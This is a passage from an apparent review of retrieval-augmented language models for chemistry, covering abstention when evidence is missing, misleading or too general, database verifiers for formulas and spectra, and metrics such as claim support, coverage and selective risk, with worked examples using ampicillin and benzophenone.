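Setiawan compared five policies. The first was an instruction to use only the passages. The second added an instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information, and the third added one to reason first about whether they did. In the fourth, the model answered again from memory and abstained if it was confident in a different answer. The fifth used a separate program to check whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. The table shows how often the models abstained, in percent, averaged over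 the three models and two question sets.

| Policy | Full | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 8.3 | 8.6 | 93.9 | 41.8 |
| Abstain if they are insufficient | 20.7 | 21.0 | 99.7 | 58.4 |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 21.5 | 24.0 | 100 | 62.2 |
| Compare with answer from memory | 66.6 | 67.1 | 99.9 | 86.7 |
| Check passages against memory | 45.3 | 58.7 | 99.8 | 86.0 |

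With the instruction to abstain, the models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions whose evidence was misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct, so the models gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions with misleading evidence.

The instruction tells the model to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer. When the evidence is missing, they don't, so the model abstains. An altered passage passes the check because it still contains an answer, and it would count as sufficient context under Joren and colleagues' definition. More reasoning about sufficiency can't fix this, because the check doesn't test whether the information is correct.

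Comparing the passages with memory caught more of the false answers but also lost many correct ones. With full evidence, models following the fourth policy abstained on about half the questions they had answered correctly under the plain instruction, and those following the fifth abstained on 31%. These policies also depend on what the model can recall about the subject. On one set of questions, the smallest model declined to answer from memory 95% of the time, so the comparison rarely had any effect. The same problem would arise with obscure compounds.

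False evidence was easier to notice when it had to fit with other facts. The models abstained on 81.7% of misleading questions that required combining several facts, compared with 52.4% of simpler ones. Setiawan suggests that this is because changing a name often breaks the link between facts. Similarly, the name, structure, formula and mass in a chemical record should all agree. Software can check this without relying on the model, although a wrong isomer would still pass the formula and mass checks.

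The degraded condition is a weak test of how models handle incomplete evidence, because three of the five slots still held the answer. Setiawan also did not test any frontier models, which may be better at detecting a false passage.

### Evidence that is almost enough

Models may answer despite an instruction to abstain, even when the evidence contains nothing false. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (September 2026) told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Each model still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused many answerable questions. Phi-4, which had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, refused 18.3% of the answerable questions.

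These results look very different from the near-perfect abstention in Setiawan's missing condition, probably in part because many of the gaps in the evidence were smaller. For example, if the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, the passages might name the director but leave out his birth year. The two studies also used different models and answer formats, which may explain some of the difference.

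Chen, Hua and Xiao built a program called RINSE that scores whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question before a model writes the answer. It checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages together are sufficient. They measured how often a method scored sufficient passages higher than insufficient ones, where 0.5 is chance. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six data sets, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna using the prompt from *Sufficient Context*.

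Four other methods had a small model generate an answer, then judged the evidence using measures such as the model's confidence in that answer. They scored only 0.503 to 0.520 on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events. The model couldn't have learned about these events in training, but it was still confident in answers that the passages didn't support.

The near-chance result applies only to NeoQA. The same four methods averaged 0.562 to 0.647 over all six data sets, and one reached 0.929 on questions about Wikipedia articles. But a compound that nobody has written about is like an invented news event, because the model has nothing to recall about either. The model's confidence in an answer about such a compound may therefore be a poor guide to whether the database supports the answer.

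RINSE is also less effective in practice than one might expect from its score. When it was used to decide whether the 12 models should answer, the share of questions they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% where the evidence was insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% where it was sufficient. RINSE compares the words of a question with those of a passage, so it would need a different design for spectral peak lists, which contain no words.

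### Evidence that supports only a category

A passage can be accurate but too general. In *CLADE* (November 2026), Rayeed, Stewart and Ma give the example of a question about which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. CLADE stands for "Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence", but it refers to the mistake of guessing a specific member after reading only about the category.

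The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions whose options were five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". The table shows percentages averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| The passage contained | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact disease | 73.9 | 8.8 | 17.3 |
| Only its category | 31.3 | 29.8 | 38.9 |
| Neither | 19.8 | 12.3 | 67.9 |

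The three rows cover different questions, which could explain some of the difference. A second experiment avoided this by editing the same passages. Models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the exact disease was replaced with its category than when the sentence was deleted, and they gave wrong answers 5.1 points more often. Telling models to abstain when the passage named only a broad category made them more cautious with every kind of passage, including those that named the exact disease.

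The multiple-choice format prevented models from giving the most useful response, which was to name the category. Rayeed and colleagues removed the options in a smaller test. When a passage named only the category, no model gave the exact disease, but 17.5 to 45.0% of the answers named the category. Those answers were less specific than the question required, but the evidence supported them.

A chemist can do the same by naming a compound class or a short list instead of a single compound:

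| Evidence | Supported answer | Too specific |
|---|---|---|
| A mass spectrum that fits all three dihydroxybenzenes equally well | a dihydroxybenzene | catechol |
| A match that can't separate threonine from homoserine | an amide of one or the other | the threonine amide |
| A precise mass that fits only C₁₃H₁₀O | a compound with this formula | benzophenone |

In the last row, xanthene and 9-fluorenol have the same formula as benzophenone. A class name can also be too specific, since the evidence supports it only if every remaining candidate belongs to that class. If a search for benzophenone returns acetophenone, "contains a benzene ring attached to a carbon-oxygen group" would be true of benzophenone, but "a methyl ketone" would not.

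A database can list the members of a category once the category is known. In *CLADE*, the list for the right category contained the expected disease 98.5% of the time. Finding the right category was harder, because an article about a drug mentions several, including side effects and other uses. When a model chose the category from the article, the list contained the expected disease for only 30.0% of the questions.

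Even with the right category, Qwen2.5-7B chose a correct disease from the list only 35.9% of the time, while always choosing the one with the most PubMed abstracts was right 46.8% of the time. Like PubChem's order in the mass-spectrum rankings, this rule favors well-known answers and would be little help with an obscure compound.

### Questions that the evidence partly covers

Chemists often ask for several facts at once, such as a compound's melting point, boiling point and solubility, and a record may contain only some of them. In a November 2026 pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested three-part questions about immigration, education and software, with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts.

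By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts of questions that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover a part, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also became slightly too cautious, withholding 7% of the answers that the material did contain.

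Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model answered a question about using one with a flat "No". A model could make the same mistake with a library search by turning "best match" into "identified as". This error is easy to miss because the source does discuss the subject.

The measured error rate also depends on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the instructed models added unsupported claims to 2% and 8% of the covered parts. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates for the same answers were 17% and 19%. The pilot had only 30 cases, all by one author, so the large drop after the added sentence is more informative than the exact rates.

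### Abstention on mass spectra

None of these five experiments used spectra or chemical structures. *CLADE* asked about drugs and diseases, but its evidence was ordinary text.

Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, directly tested abstention on mass spectra, although with a neural network that is not a language model. The network predicts a molecular fingerprint from a spectrum and ranks candidate structures by their similarity to it. A second step accepts the top candidate only if a confidence score is high enough, and otherwise leaves the spectrum for an expert.

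One simple confidence score is the gap in similarity between the top two candidates. If their similarities are 0.82 and 0.60, the program might accept the first, but if they are 0.82 and 0.81, it should probably abstain. Raising the required gap involves the same trade-off as requiring several programs to agree.

Scores based on the ranking worked better than scores based on the network's confidence in individual fingerprint bits. This makes sense because a network can predict nearly every bit with high confidence and still fail to separate two isomers that share them. The researchers also used a method that lets a chemist set a maximum error rate, then uses a separate set of solved spectra to choose the threshold for accepting an answer. With high probability, the error rate among accepted answers stays below that maximum if the new spectra resemble the solved ones.

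The main weakness for real samples is that the correct structure was always among the candidates, as in the MS-AGG tests. A large gap shows only that the top candidate is a better match than the other candidates on the list.

### chemsource's fallback label

In *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Enable Scalable Chemical Source Classification in Metabolomics Workflows*, chemsource automatically assigns the label INFO when there is no text for a compound. The language model can also choose INFO when the text doesn't settle where the compound comes from. The automatic rule is safer because it doesn't depend on the model recognizing that the evidence is insufficient.

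The researchers tested chemsource with GPT-4o on 4,953 compounds that experts had labeled by hand as medical, food, personal care, industrial or made by the body, with more than one label where appropriate. It classified 4,152 and left the rest, about 16%, unclassified. Its labels exactly matched the experts' for 75% of the compounds, and another 14% differed by one category. The 75% seems to refer only to the classified compounds, in which case exact matches would be about 63% of the full set.

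The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the compounds came from a drug library and the experts had labeled all of them medical. Medical was the only label for 3,454 of them, so a program that gave every compound only that label would have matched the experts on about 70% of the full set. When the researchers ignored the medical label and looked at the 651 compounds with other labels, exact agreement fell to 46%.

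Some of the disagreements arose because the original experts had missed labels. Only 10% of chemsource's industrial labels and 30% of its personal care labels matched the original experts' labels. But when independent experts reviewed labels that the original experts hadn't assigned, they found evidence for 87% of the 294 industrial labels and 83% of the 196 personal care labels.

GPT-4.1 without retrieved text had similar accuracy in each category, though it classified only 3,712 compounds. As with ChemRAG-Bench, the accuracy scores alone don't show that chemsource's answers came from the text, but retrieval still gives the user a source to check.

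The fallback label also doesn't help when the search finds the wrong text. "Aquaphor" is a trade name for the diuretic xipamide, but chemsource retrieved the Wikipedia page for a skincare brand with the same name. Incomplete text also caused errors. In data from untreated mice, chemsource labeled several natural metabolites as purely medical because the PubMed abstracts it found focused on their medical uses.

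Another mouse result shows how an error in the spectral search can carry over into chemsource's classification. A library match suggested that the drug miltefosine was present in 45% of the samples, and chemsource classified it as medical. The researchers think the compound was probably a natural isomer with a similar spectrum. The text that chemsource retrieved about miltefosine could have been accurate, so neither rule would have triggered the INFO label.

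## Checking chemical claims against a database after the model has answered

After a model answers, a program can look up the facts it stated. Polat, Kurban and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, using four models and 528 prompts about molecules and crystals. When their program found a wrong molecular formula, it gave the model the right one and asked again. This cut the share of the models' formulas that were wrong from 22% to 4%. Looking up every compound in PubChem beforehand worked even better, so checking afterward is most useful when the question doesn't name the compound, as with an unknown spectrum.

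### One claim, step by step

The program, called a verifier, extracts claims that pair a substance with a formula, a symmetry or a number. It tries the cheapest check first:

| Tier | Check | Share of checkable claims settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is the SMILES or formula well formed? | 40.9% |
| 1 | Does the formula or space group (a crystal's symmetry) match the database record? | 48.7% |
| 1.5 | Does the property match a tabulated value? | 10.4% |
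| 3 | Does a quantum-chemical calculation agree? | 0% |

Polat and colleagues dropped a planned Tier 2, and no claim in the test needed Tier 3. The reference values come from PubChem for molecules, the Materials Project for crystals and a NIST database for dipole moments.

Suppose a model writes that the antibiotic ampicillin has the formula C₁₆H₁₉N₃O₅S and a molar mass of 349.4. That formula adds up to 365.4, so at least one of the claims is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. Tier 0 passes the formula because it is well formed. It is the formula of amoxicillin, a related antibiotic with one more oxygen. Tier 1 looks up ampicillin in PubChem, finds C₁₆H₁₉N₃O₄S and flags the claim. The program then gives the model this formula and asks for a corrected answer. The new formula adds up to 349.4, which matches the stated mass.

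The original verifier didn't check arithmetic, so it would have missed the error if the model had given the right formula and a mass of 365.4. Polat and colleagues tested the verifier on 52 tasks that required a further step, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula. Accuracy was 83% before the underlying facts were corrected and 80% after. Most of the flags concerned side remarks, and an audit found that 203 of 205 had no bearing on the answer. When the researchers added a tier that calculates the final quantity from the verified facts, accuracy rose to 90%. Nearly all of that gain came from one model, Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy went from 73% to 100%.

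### Which models improved

The researchers sorted the substances into four groups by rarity. Without any checks, the models gave no wrong formulas for the best-known compounds, but 58% were wrong in the rarest group, which includes recent drugs such as lenacapavir and sotorasib. The table shows the share of wrong formulas for each model:

| Model | Unchecked | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% |
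| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% |

Only the improvements for DeepSeek and Qwen were statistically significant. GPT-5.5 had almost no errors to correct.

Rethinking an answer can't recover a formula the model never learned. Asking the models to criticize their own answers without tools changed the error rate by at most one percentage point. A longer procedure, in which the model wrote verification questions about its answer, answered them separately and then revised, lowered the error rate only from 21.7% to 18.8%.

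### Selective and blanket retrieval

Blanket retrieval fetches data for every question, while selective retrieval fetches it only when it seems needed. In the selective systems that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveys, the model decides when it lacks information. Polat and colleagues instead retrieve data when a check fails, so a wrong formula can trigger retrieval even if the model is confident in it.

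The program supplied a reference value for 31.5% of the formula answers, which is 3.2 times fewer retrievals than blanket retrieval, where every answer gets one. This count excludes the lookups the verifier needs to check the formulas. The corrections also take extra model calls. By the paper's estimate, the full evaluation cost $46 with selective correction and $26 with blanket retrieval.

Which method is more accurate depends on how one counts answers without a readable formula. In the last column below, they count as failures. Two figures in that column, for no retrieval and for the live lookup, are calculated from the other published numbers.

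| Set-up | Wrong, among formulas given | No readable formula | Wrong or no readable formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 22% | 20–22% | about 38% |
| Selective correction | 4% | 22% | 25% |
| Right value supplied every time ("oracle") | 0.3% | 42% | 43% |
| Live PubChem lookup every time | 0.2% | 4.8% | about 5% |

In the oracle set-up, the program took the right value from the same records used for grading, so retrieval could never fail. The model then answered in its own words. It almost never gave a wrong formula, but 42% of its answers had no formula that the grading program could read. The oracle therefore scores higher than selective correction when only readable formulas count, but lower when every answer counts. Polat and colleagues prefer to count every answer, which they call intention-to-treat. The term comes from clinical trials, where researchers count every patient assigned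 to a drug, including those who stopped taking it.

Most of the oracle's missing answers were not abstentions, though, since 65% contained the right formula in a form that the program could not link to the compound. With selective correction, the program missed about 24% of formulas only because the model wrote the numbers as subscripts. A chemist could have read many of the "missing" formulas in both set-ups, so the gap between 43% and 25% is partly due to formatting.

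The live lookup is the more practical comparison. It found all 141 compounds in PubChem and beat selective correction on both measures. The paper doesn't explain why the live lookup's answers were much easier to read than the oracle's. Its abstract highlights the win over the oracle, while the live lookup's formula results appear mainly in the supplement.

Looking values up first is harder for crystals. The live lookup returned formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) for only 23 of 101 materials. When the program had the right value and gave it to the model to restate, 1.0% of the answers failed, compared with 33% for selective correction.

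It makes sense to fetch the PubChem record before the model answers a question about a named compound in the database. That isn't possible when the name first appears in the answer, or when the model adds a fact about a compound that nobody asked about.

### Detection and repair

The effect of the correction step depends on how often the verifier catches an error and how often the model then fixes it:

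error after = e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b

Here e is the error rate before correction, d is the share of errors that the verifier flags, and r is the share of flagged errors that the model corrects. The second part covers damage to correct answers, where f is the share of correct answers that the verifier wrongly flags and b is the share of those flagged answers that the model then makes wrong.

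For formulas, the model's error rate (e) was 22%, the verifier flagged 82% of the errors (d), and the model repaired 97% of those flagged (r). At these rates, 220 out of 1,000 formulas would be wrong. The verifier would flag about 180 of them and the model would repair 175, leaving 45 errors, or 4.5%. The verifier would have missed about 40 of these, so perfect repair would remove only the other five. This estimate leaves out right answers that correction made wrong. There were few in the test, where correction fixed 86 formulas and broke 6.

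The gap between catching errors and repairing them was wider for formation energies. The verifier caught only 19% of the wrong values, and none of Qwen's 57. The models repaired at least 80% of the errors it flagged, but the overall error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

Polat and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is detecting errors rather than repairing them. That holds for their design, in which every flag comes with the correct value. They also tried flagging a formation energy when the model's repeated answers disagreed. This raised detection from 19% to about 95%, but it also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values. The error rate didn't improve, because the model had no reference value to copy, and only 46% of the flagged answers were right on the next attempt. For a compound with no database record, repair could easily be the harder step.

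An older benchmark, *MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), also supports this. It gave models faulty descriptions of 525 molecules and no reference values. Grok-3 was the best of the general-purpose models at naming the types of error present, with an F1 score of 66.6%. (F1 combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors flagged.) When the models had to correct a marked error, GPT-4o judged the corrections and accepted 7.4% of Grok-3's and at most 12.5% of any model's. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2026 study's repair rates of 80 to 97%, because *MOLERR2FIX* used longer descriptions and older models.

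### Errors that the verifier misses

The verifier can only check claims written in a format it can parse. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, and the correction step didn't correct them because the model wrote them with subscripts. A few lines of code could convert subscripts to ordinary digits, but Polat and colleagues had finalized the extraction program before the test and chose not to change it.

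Every molecule in the test was in PubChem, so the results don't show what happens when a compound has no record. The study's trust score, the share of checked claims that pass, predicted whether an answer was right better than the models' stated confidence did. But the score leaves out claims that can't be checked, so an answer with one verified claim and nine uncheckable ones scores 100%. A report to the user should therefore list unchecked claims separately.

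Other systems use evidence beyond database records. *HalluMat* (2025) compares materials text with several retrieved sources and reports 30% fewer hallucinations than in standard model output. *PHYVER* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) generates a structure for the material in a claim, adjusts it with a model of the forces between atoms, and checks whether the computed properties support the claim. This could work for materials that aren't in any database, but if the program generates the wrong structure, it checks the claim against the properties of a different material.

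The verifier can also check a claim against the wrong compound, because it links each value to the nearest name. In the false sentence "Ampicillin, unlike amoxicillin, has the formula C₁₆H₁₉N₃O₅S," the nearest name is amoxicillin, which does have that formula, so the claim could pass. If the sentence gave the correct formula for ampicillin, the verifier could wrongly flag it as an error.

Better sentence parsing would fix that example, but the formula check could still miss a wrong identification. If a sample contains cefradine and the model writes "The compound is ampicillin, C₁₆H₁₉N₃O₄S", the answer passes because the two antibiotics are isomers. A wrong answer can pass even when the two compounds have different formulas. The check only compares the formula with the name the model gave, so "The compound is caffeine, C₈H₁₀N₄O₂" would pass for any sample.

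*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a similar failure in biographies. A paragraph about "Dick Hanley" mixed facts about a football figure and a swimmer with the same name. Wikipedia supported each fact, but no one person matched them all. A claim can also leave out a condition that makes it true. Titanium dioxide has space group No. 136 as rutile and No. 141 as anatase, but the live lookup in Polat and colleagues' study returned No. 141 for rutile. *TriQua* (2026) deals with this by storing each claim with its qualifiers, which here would include the crystal form.

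A correct claim can disagree with the database. The verifier at first flagged 116 band gaps (the energy needed to free an electron in a solid), but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The reference values came from a type of calculation that gives gaps 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. After Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the measured error rate for band gaps fell from 34.6% to zero. Without that change, the program would have replaced correct values with ones that were too low.

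False alarms were common for formulas too. The verifier caught 92% of the wrong formulas in the models' original answers, but only 51% of its flags were correct. A language model acting as judge without tools caught 71%, and 86% of its flags were correct. However, the judge did not provide a reference value for the repair.

The verifier also cannot catch an error in PubChem itself. It would change a correct answer to match the faulty record, and the grading would count the wrong answer as correct because the reference answers for molecules came from PubChem.

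### Spectral claims

Polat and colleagues checked molecular formulas, space groups, crystal systems, formation energies, band gaps and dipole moments. They didn't check any spectral peaks or assignments, so the fall from 22% to 4% doesn't measure how well a verifier would work on a model's reading of a spectrum.

Some spectral checks are easy to automate, such as whether the number of hydrogens in a list of NMR signals matches the number in the formula. *MolQuest* (2026) used language models for this kind of check while building a benchmark, and people had to correct several recurring mistakes. The models misread spectra in which the hydrogen of an OH group was missing, which is normal, and flagged valid peaks that had shifted slightly. They also confused a molecule's mass with the mass of its ion. Ampicillin has an exact mass of 349.110, but with an added proton it appears at 350.117, so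 a check that ignores the proton would wrongly report an error.

A program can also test whether a fragment in a proposed structure has the right mass for a peak. *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5* (2026) does this with a tolerance of 20 parts per million and allows for up to two hydrogens gained or lost. It describes a match as a possibility, "not a verified fragment assignment". Benzophenone's peak at 105.033 fits C₇H₅O however those atoms are connected, so a mass check can rule out an assignment but not confirm it.

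### Checking terms and structures in descriptions

Models also write paragraphs about what a molecule is and does. Mol-Hallu, a metric from 2025, estimates how well a reference description supports each scientific term in the model's description, then calculates an F1 score. If the reference supports four of the model's five terms, and those four cover half of the terms in the reference, precision is 80%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3, or 62%.

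Its developers found that shortcuts in the training data, which link molecules to biological facts, make unsupported terms more common. Further training on pairs of better and worse descriptions, built with a database of chemical entities, made the terms more accurate.

A false sentence can still do well on a score based on terms. For example, bacteria use the enzyme beta-lactamase to destroy ampicillin. The sentence "Ampicillin destroys beta-lactamase" reverses this but uses the same terms as a correct description. Mol-Hallu also needs a reference description, so it is better suited to comparing models on known molecules than to checking an answer about a new one.

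*Trustworthy Molecular AI* (Cook and Masala, 2026, ICCS computational science conference) presents three checks for written descriptions of molecules. The first uses RDKit to compute a molecule's functional groups, ring sizes and properties from its SMILES, then compares them with the claims in the description. The second scores grammar and vocabulary. The third looks up the description's technical terms in DrugBank, a database of drugs.

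Three small models were tested on 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. Llama 3.1 8B got a perfect grammar score for a description that misidentified acetic acid as formaldehyde, while TxGemma identified the compound correctly and scored 0.808. When TxGemma and Llama gave a log P, they were off by about 2.6 on average, an error of several hundredfold in the ratio of the compound's concentrations in octanol and water. The reference values were calculated with RDKit, so a model that correctly recalled a measured value could still lose points, as with the band gaps.

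The paper gives no overall rates for false functional groups or unmatched DrugBank terms, so it doesn't show how many errors those two checks catch. The DrugBank check matches terms, so it would probably pass the reversed sentence about beta-lactamase. The RDKit check treats two functional group names as a match if they differ by up to three letters, to allow for variations in wording. "Amide" and "amine" differ by one letter, so unless the program tries exact matches first, it could accept one in place of the other.

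The RDKit check also covers only some features of a structure. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model described a molecule as glucose with a sulfate group at position 6, when it was galactose with the sulfate at position 4. The two molecules are isomers with the same functional groups and ring size, so the wrong description would probably pass the check. Comparing their InChIKeys would catch the error.

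## Scoring the search, the evidence and the answer separately

Looking up a model's claims can show that they are true, but not that the model got them from a record. To find that out, an evaluator has to log each step and score the steps separately. For each question, the log should contain:

- the exact query, including any SMILES, mass tolerance and filters
- the identifiers of the records returned, and any error or timeout
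- the text that the program passed to the model
- the answer, split into individual claims

The evaluator can check whether the search returned the right record, whether each claim follows from the retrieved text, and whether each claim is true. The check for truth needs a source other than the retrieved record, or an answer that repeats a mistake in the record will count as correct.

### What to measure

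Retrieval recall is the share of questions for which the search returned the right record. In chemistry, a program can usually measure it by comparing InChIKeys, which is safer than asking a language model whether a record is relevant. In a 2025 competition that NIST helped run, the best automated relevance judges agreed with people only 30 to 34% of the time, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

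The right record may still lack part of the answer. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measures claim recall, the share of the correct answer's claims that the retrieved text contains. If a chemist asks for a melting point, a boiling point and a density, and the record has only the first two, claim recall is 67%.

For the answer itself, Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, use a language model to split it into short statements and decide whether each one follows from the retrieved text:

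claim-level support = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Suppose the retrieved record gives only benzophenone's formula and melting point, and the model writes that benzophenone is C₁₃H₁₀O, melts at 48 °C, boils at 305 °C and dissolves in ethanol. All four claims are true, but the record supports only the first two, so support is 50%. Ru and colleagues classify a claim that no retrieved text contains as "self-knowledge" if it is correct, as the last two are here, and as "hallucination" only if it is incorrect.

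*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly. In nearly 18,000 responses, its annotators marked the exact words, or spans, that contradicted the source or added to it. They would mark the boiling point and the ethanol claim as hallucinated, with an extra label to show that they may be true. Marking spans is harder than judging whole responses. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans.

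*Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) explains that researchers score programs that detect hallucinated spans of text by the number of characters the programs flag correctly. This is a drawback for chemistry because a wrong digit in a melting point is only one character, so it counts for much less than a long but harmless aside.

In *RAGTruth*, annotators found hallucinated spans in 68.6% of the texts that models wrote from structured data about businesses, compared with 29.1% of answers based on ordinary passages. The models are from 2023, so these rates are out of date, but the comparison is relevant to databases. Some models treated an empty field as "no". The same mistake with a chemical record could turn a blank toxicity field into a statement that the compound is not toxic.

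None of these measures accounts for abstention. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, use two that do:

coverage = answers given / all questions

selective risk = unsafe answers / answers given

An answer is unsafe if the evidence doesn't support it, even if it is true. A system can usually lower its risk, the share of its answers that are unsafe, by answering fewer questions, so the risk is hard to interpret without the coverage, the share of questions it answered. At 30% coverage, Qiu and colleagues' program, which judges whether the evidence is sufficient, had a risk of 16.4%, compared with 25.9% for a simpler method that averaged scores for separate passages. At 70% coverage, the two were about equal, at 54.6% and 53.5%. Most of the test questions were designed to have insufficient or contradictory evidence, so any method that answered 70% of them would have had a high risk.

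### An invented example with 100 queries

Suppose a chemist asks a system about 100 compounds, of which 80 are in its database. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Queries | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, right record found | 72 | 70 | 2 | 0 |
| Listed, right record missed | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Not listed | 20 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 17 | 10 |

Overall accuracy is 73%, but the system did much worse on unlisted compounds than on listed ones. It gave wrong answers for 11 of the 20 unlisted compounds (55%) and 6 of the 80 listed ones (7.5%). Accuracy on the listed compounds alone was 90%. If half the compounds were unlisted and the rates within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 47.5%.

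The separate scores also show what to fix. The search found the right record for 72 of the 80 listed compounds (90% recall), and the model reported 70 of those records correctly. Reading the retrieved records more accurately could therefore correct only two answers. The system gave 15 of its 17 wrong answers without having retrieved the right record, so teaching it to abstain in such cases would help most.

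Coverage is 90%. Selective risk is 20/90, or 22%, because it counts the three answers that were right from memory as unsafe, along with the 17 wrong ones. The error rate among the answers given is 17/90, or 19%. A report should make clear which of the two rates it uses.

*RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) reports a similar gap in a real test of 59 questions about medical guidelines. The best system answered 71% of the questions correctly, although its search found the answer for only 57.6%. If the automatic checks were right, at least eight of the correct answers were not in the retrieved text. A language model acting as judge still gave the answers an average score of 0.84 out of 1 for keeping to the retrieved text.

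The paper also reports that 33.9% of responses were "lucky guesses", but some of these must have been wrong. The lucky guesses and the 49.2% of responses counted as effective use of the evidence add up to 83.1%, but only 71% of responses were correct. Sivakumar and colleagues sorted responses by the judge's score, not by whether they were correct.

### Finding out where an answer came from

In the invented example, the 70 correct answers match the records, but the model might have produced some of them without the records. If it would give 48 °C as the melting point of benzophenone with or without the record, the answer doesn't show whether it used the record. To find out, an evaluator has to change the record the model receives and see whether the answer changes.

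| Control | Possible result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask without retrieval | 48 °C | The model can answer from memory | Whether it uses the record when it has one |
| Remove the record | Abstention | The earlier answer depended on the record | Whether the model copies other records accurately |
| Change 48 °C to 53 °C in the record | 53 °C | The value came from the record | Whether the model would notice a real error |
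| Ask about an absent compound | A melting point | The system answers without evidence | Whether its answers on listed compounds use the records |

When testing the model without retrieval, the evaluator should keep the question and the answer format the same. Otherwise a higher score with retrieval may come from the difference in prompts, as it probably did for some models in ChemRAG-Bench.

Removing the record is a more specific test because the other search results stay in place. The evaluator also has to remove copies of the information, such as a second library's record for the same compound. If the model still answers 48 °C, it may have used its memory or a copy that the evaluator missed. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the evaluator has to run each version several times.

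Qiu and colleagues applied this control to their evidence checker by removing a necessary fact from the evidence while keeping the question and answer the same. The checker's estimated probability that the evidence supported the answer fell every time, by 42 percentage points on average. When the evidence contained only irrelevant passages, the estimate fell by 80 points. Evaluators could test a language model judge the same way before relying on it.

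Altering the record gives the clearest evidence of where the model got a value, because it is unlikely to have learned the false value in training. The new value should be plausible and harmless, such as a melting point a few degrees off, and should exist only in a test copy of the database. Changing a safe dose or a flash point could hurt someone if the copy leaked.

A model that answers 53 °C has used the record, but it would probably repeat a real typing error too, as the models in Setiawan's experiment repeated planted names. A model that answers 48 °C may have ignored the record or noticed the conflict. The best response would give the record's value and say it looks wrong, so the evaluator should score that response separately.

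To confirm that a compound is absent, the evaluator should search a fixed copy of the database by InChIKey and by synonym. It is often easier to take a real compound and delete its records from the copy. A system that always abstains would score perfectly on absent compounds, so the test must also include listed ones.

### Questions that the documents couldn't answer

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares how three commercial systems responded in August 2026 to questions whose answers weren't in the source documents. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, then found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. They hadn't planned this, but kept the 18 questions to test whether the systems would abstain. Each system answered every question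 three times, so each had 54 trials in which the answer was missing.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Correct, among answers given | Answered when the documents had no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | – |

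The three systems were about equally accurate when they answered, but Gemini answered nearly every question whose answer was missing. Across the three systems, 45 of the 74 answers to these questions were correct, so most of them counted as successes under ordinary accuracy scoring.

With only 18 questions, the difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai means little, but Gemini's result is clearly different from both. These questions are also more like asking for a melting point that is missing from a compound's record than asking about a compound with no record, because the system could still find a document about the subject.

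Do Rosario and colleagues also used a score that gives +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. With these values, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. In the invented example, the score would be 73 − 4 × 17 = 5 out of 100. If the system abstained on all 20 unlisted compounds, accuracy would fall to 72%, but the score would rise to 72 − 4 × 6 = 48.

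The study counted any answer to the 18 questions as wrong, even if it was true. On this score, OpenAI came first of the three products and the researchers' own, from CustomGPT.ai, came last. The researchers told Gemini and OpenAI to decline when the documents had no answer. They didn't give CustomGPT.ai's product that instruction, but it still abstained most often.

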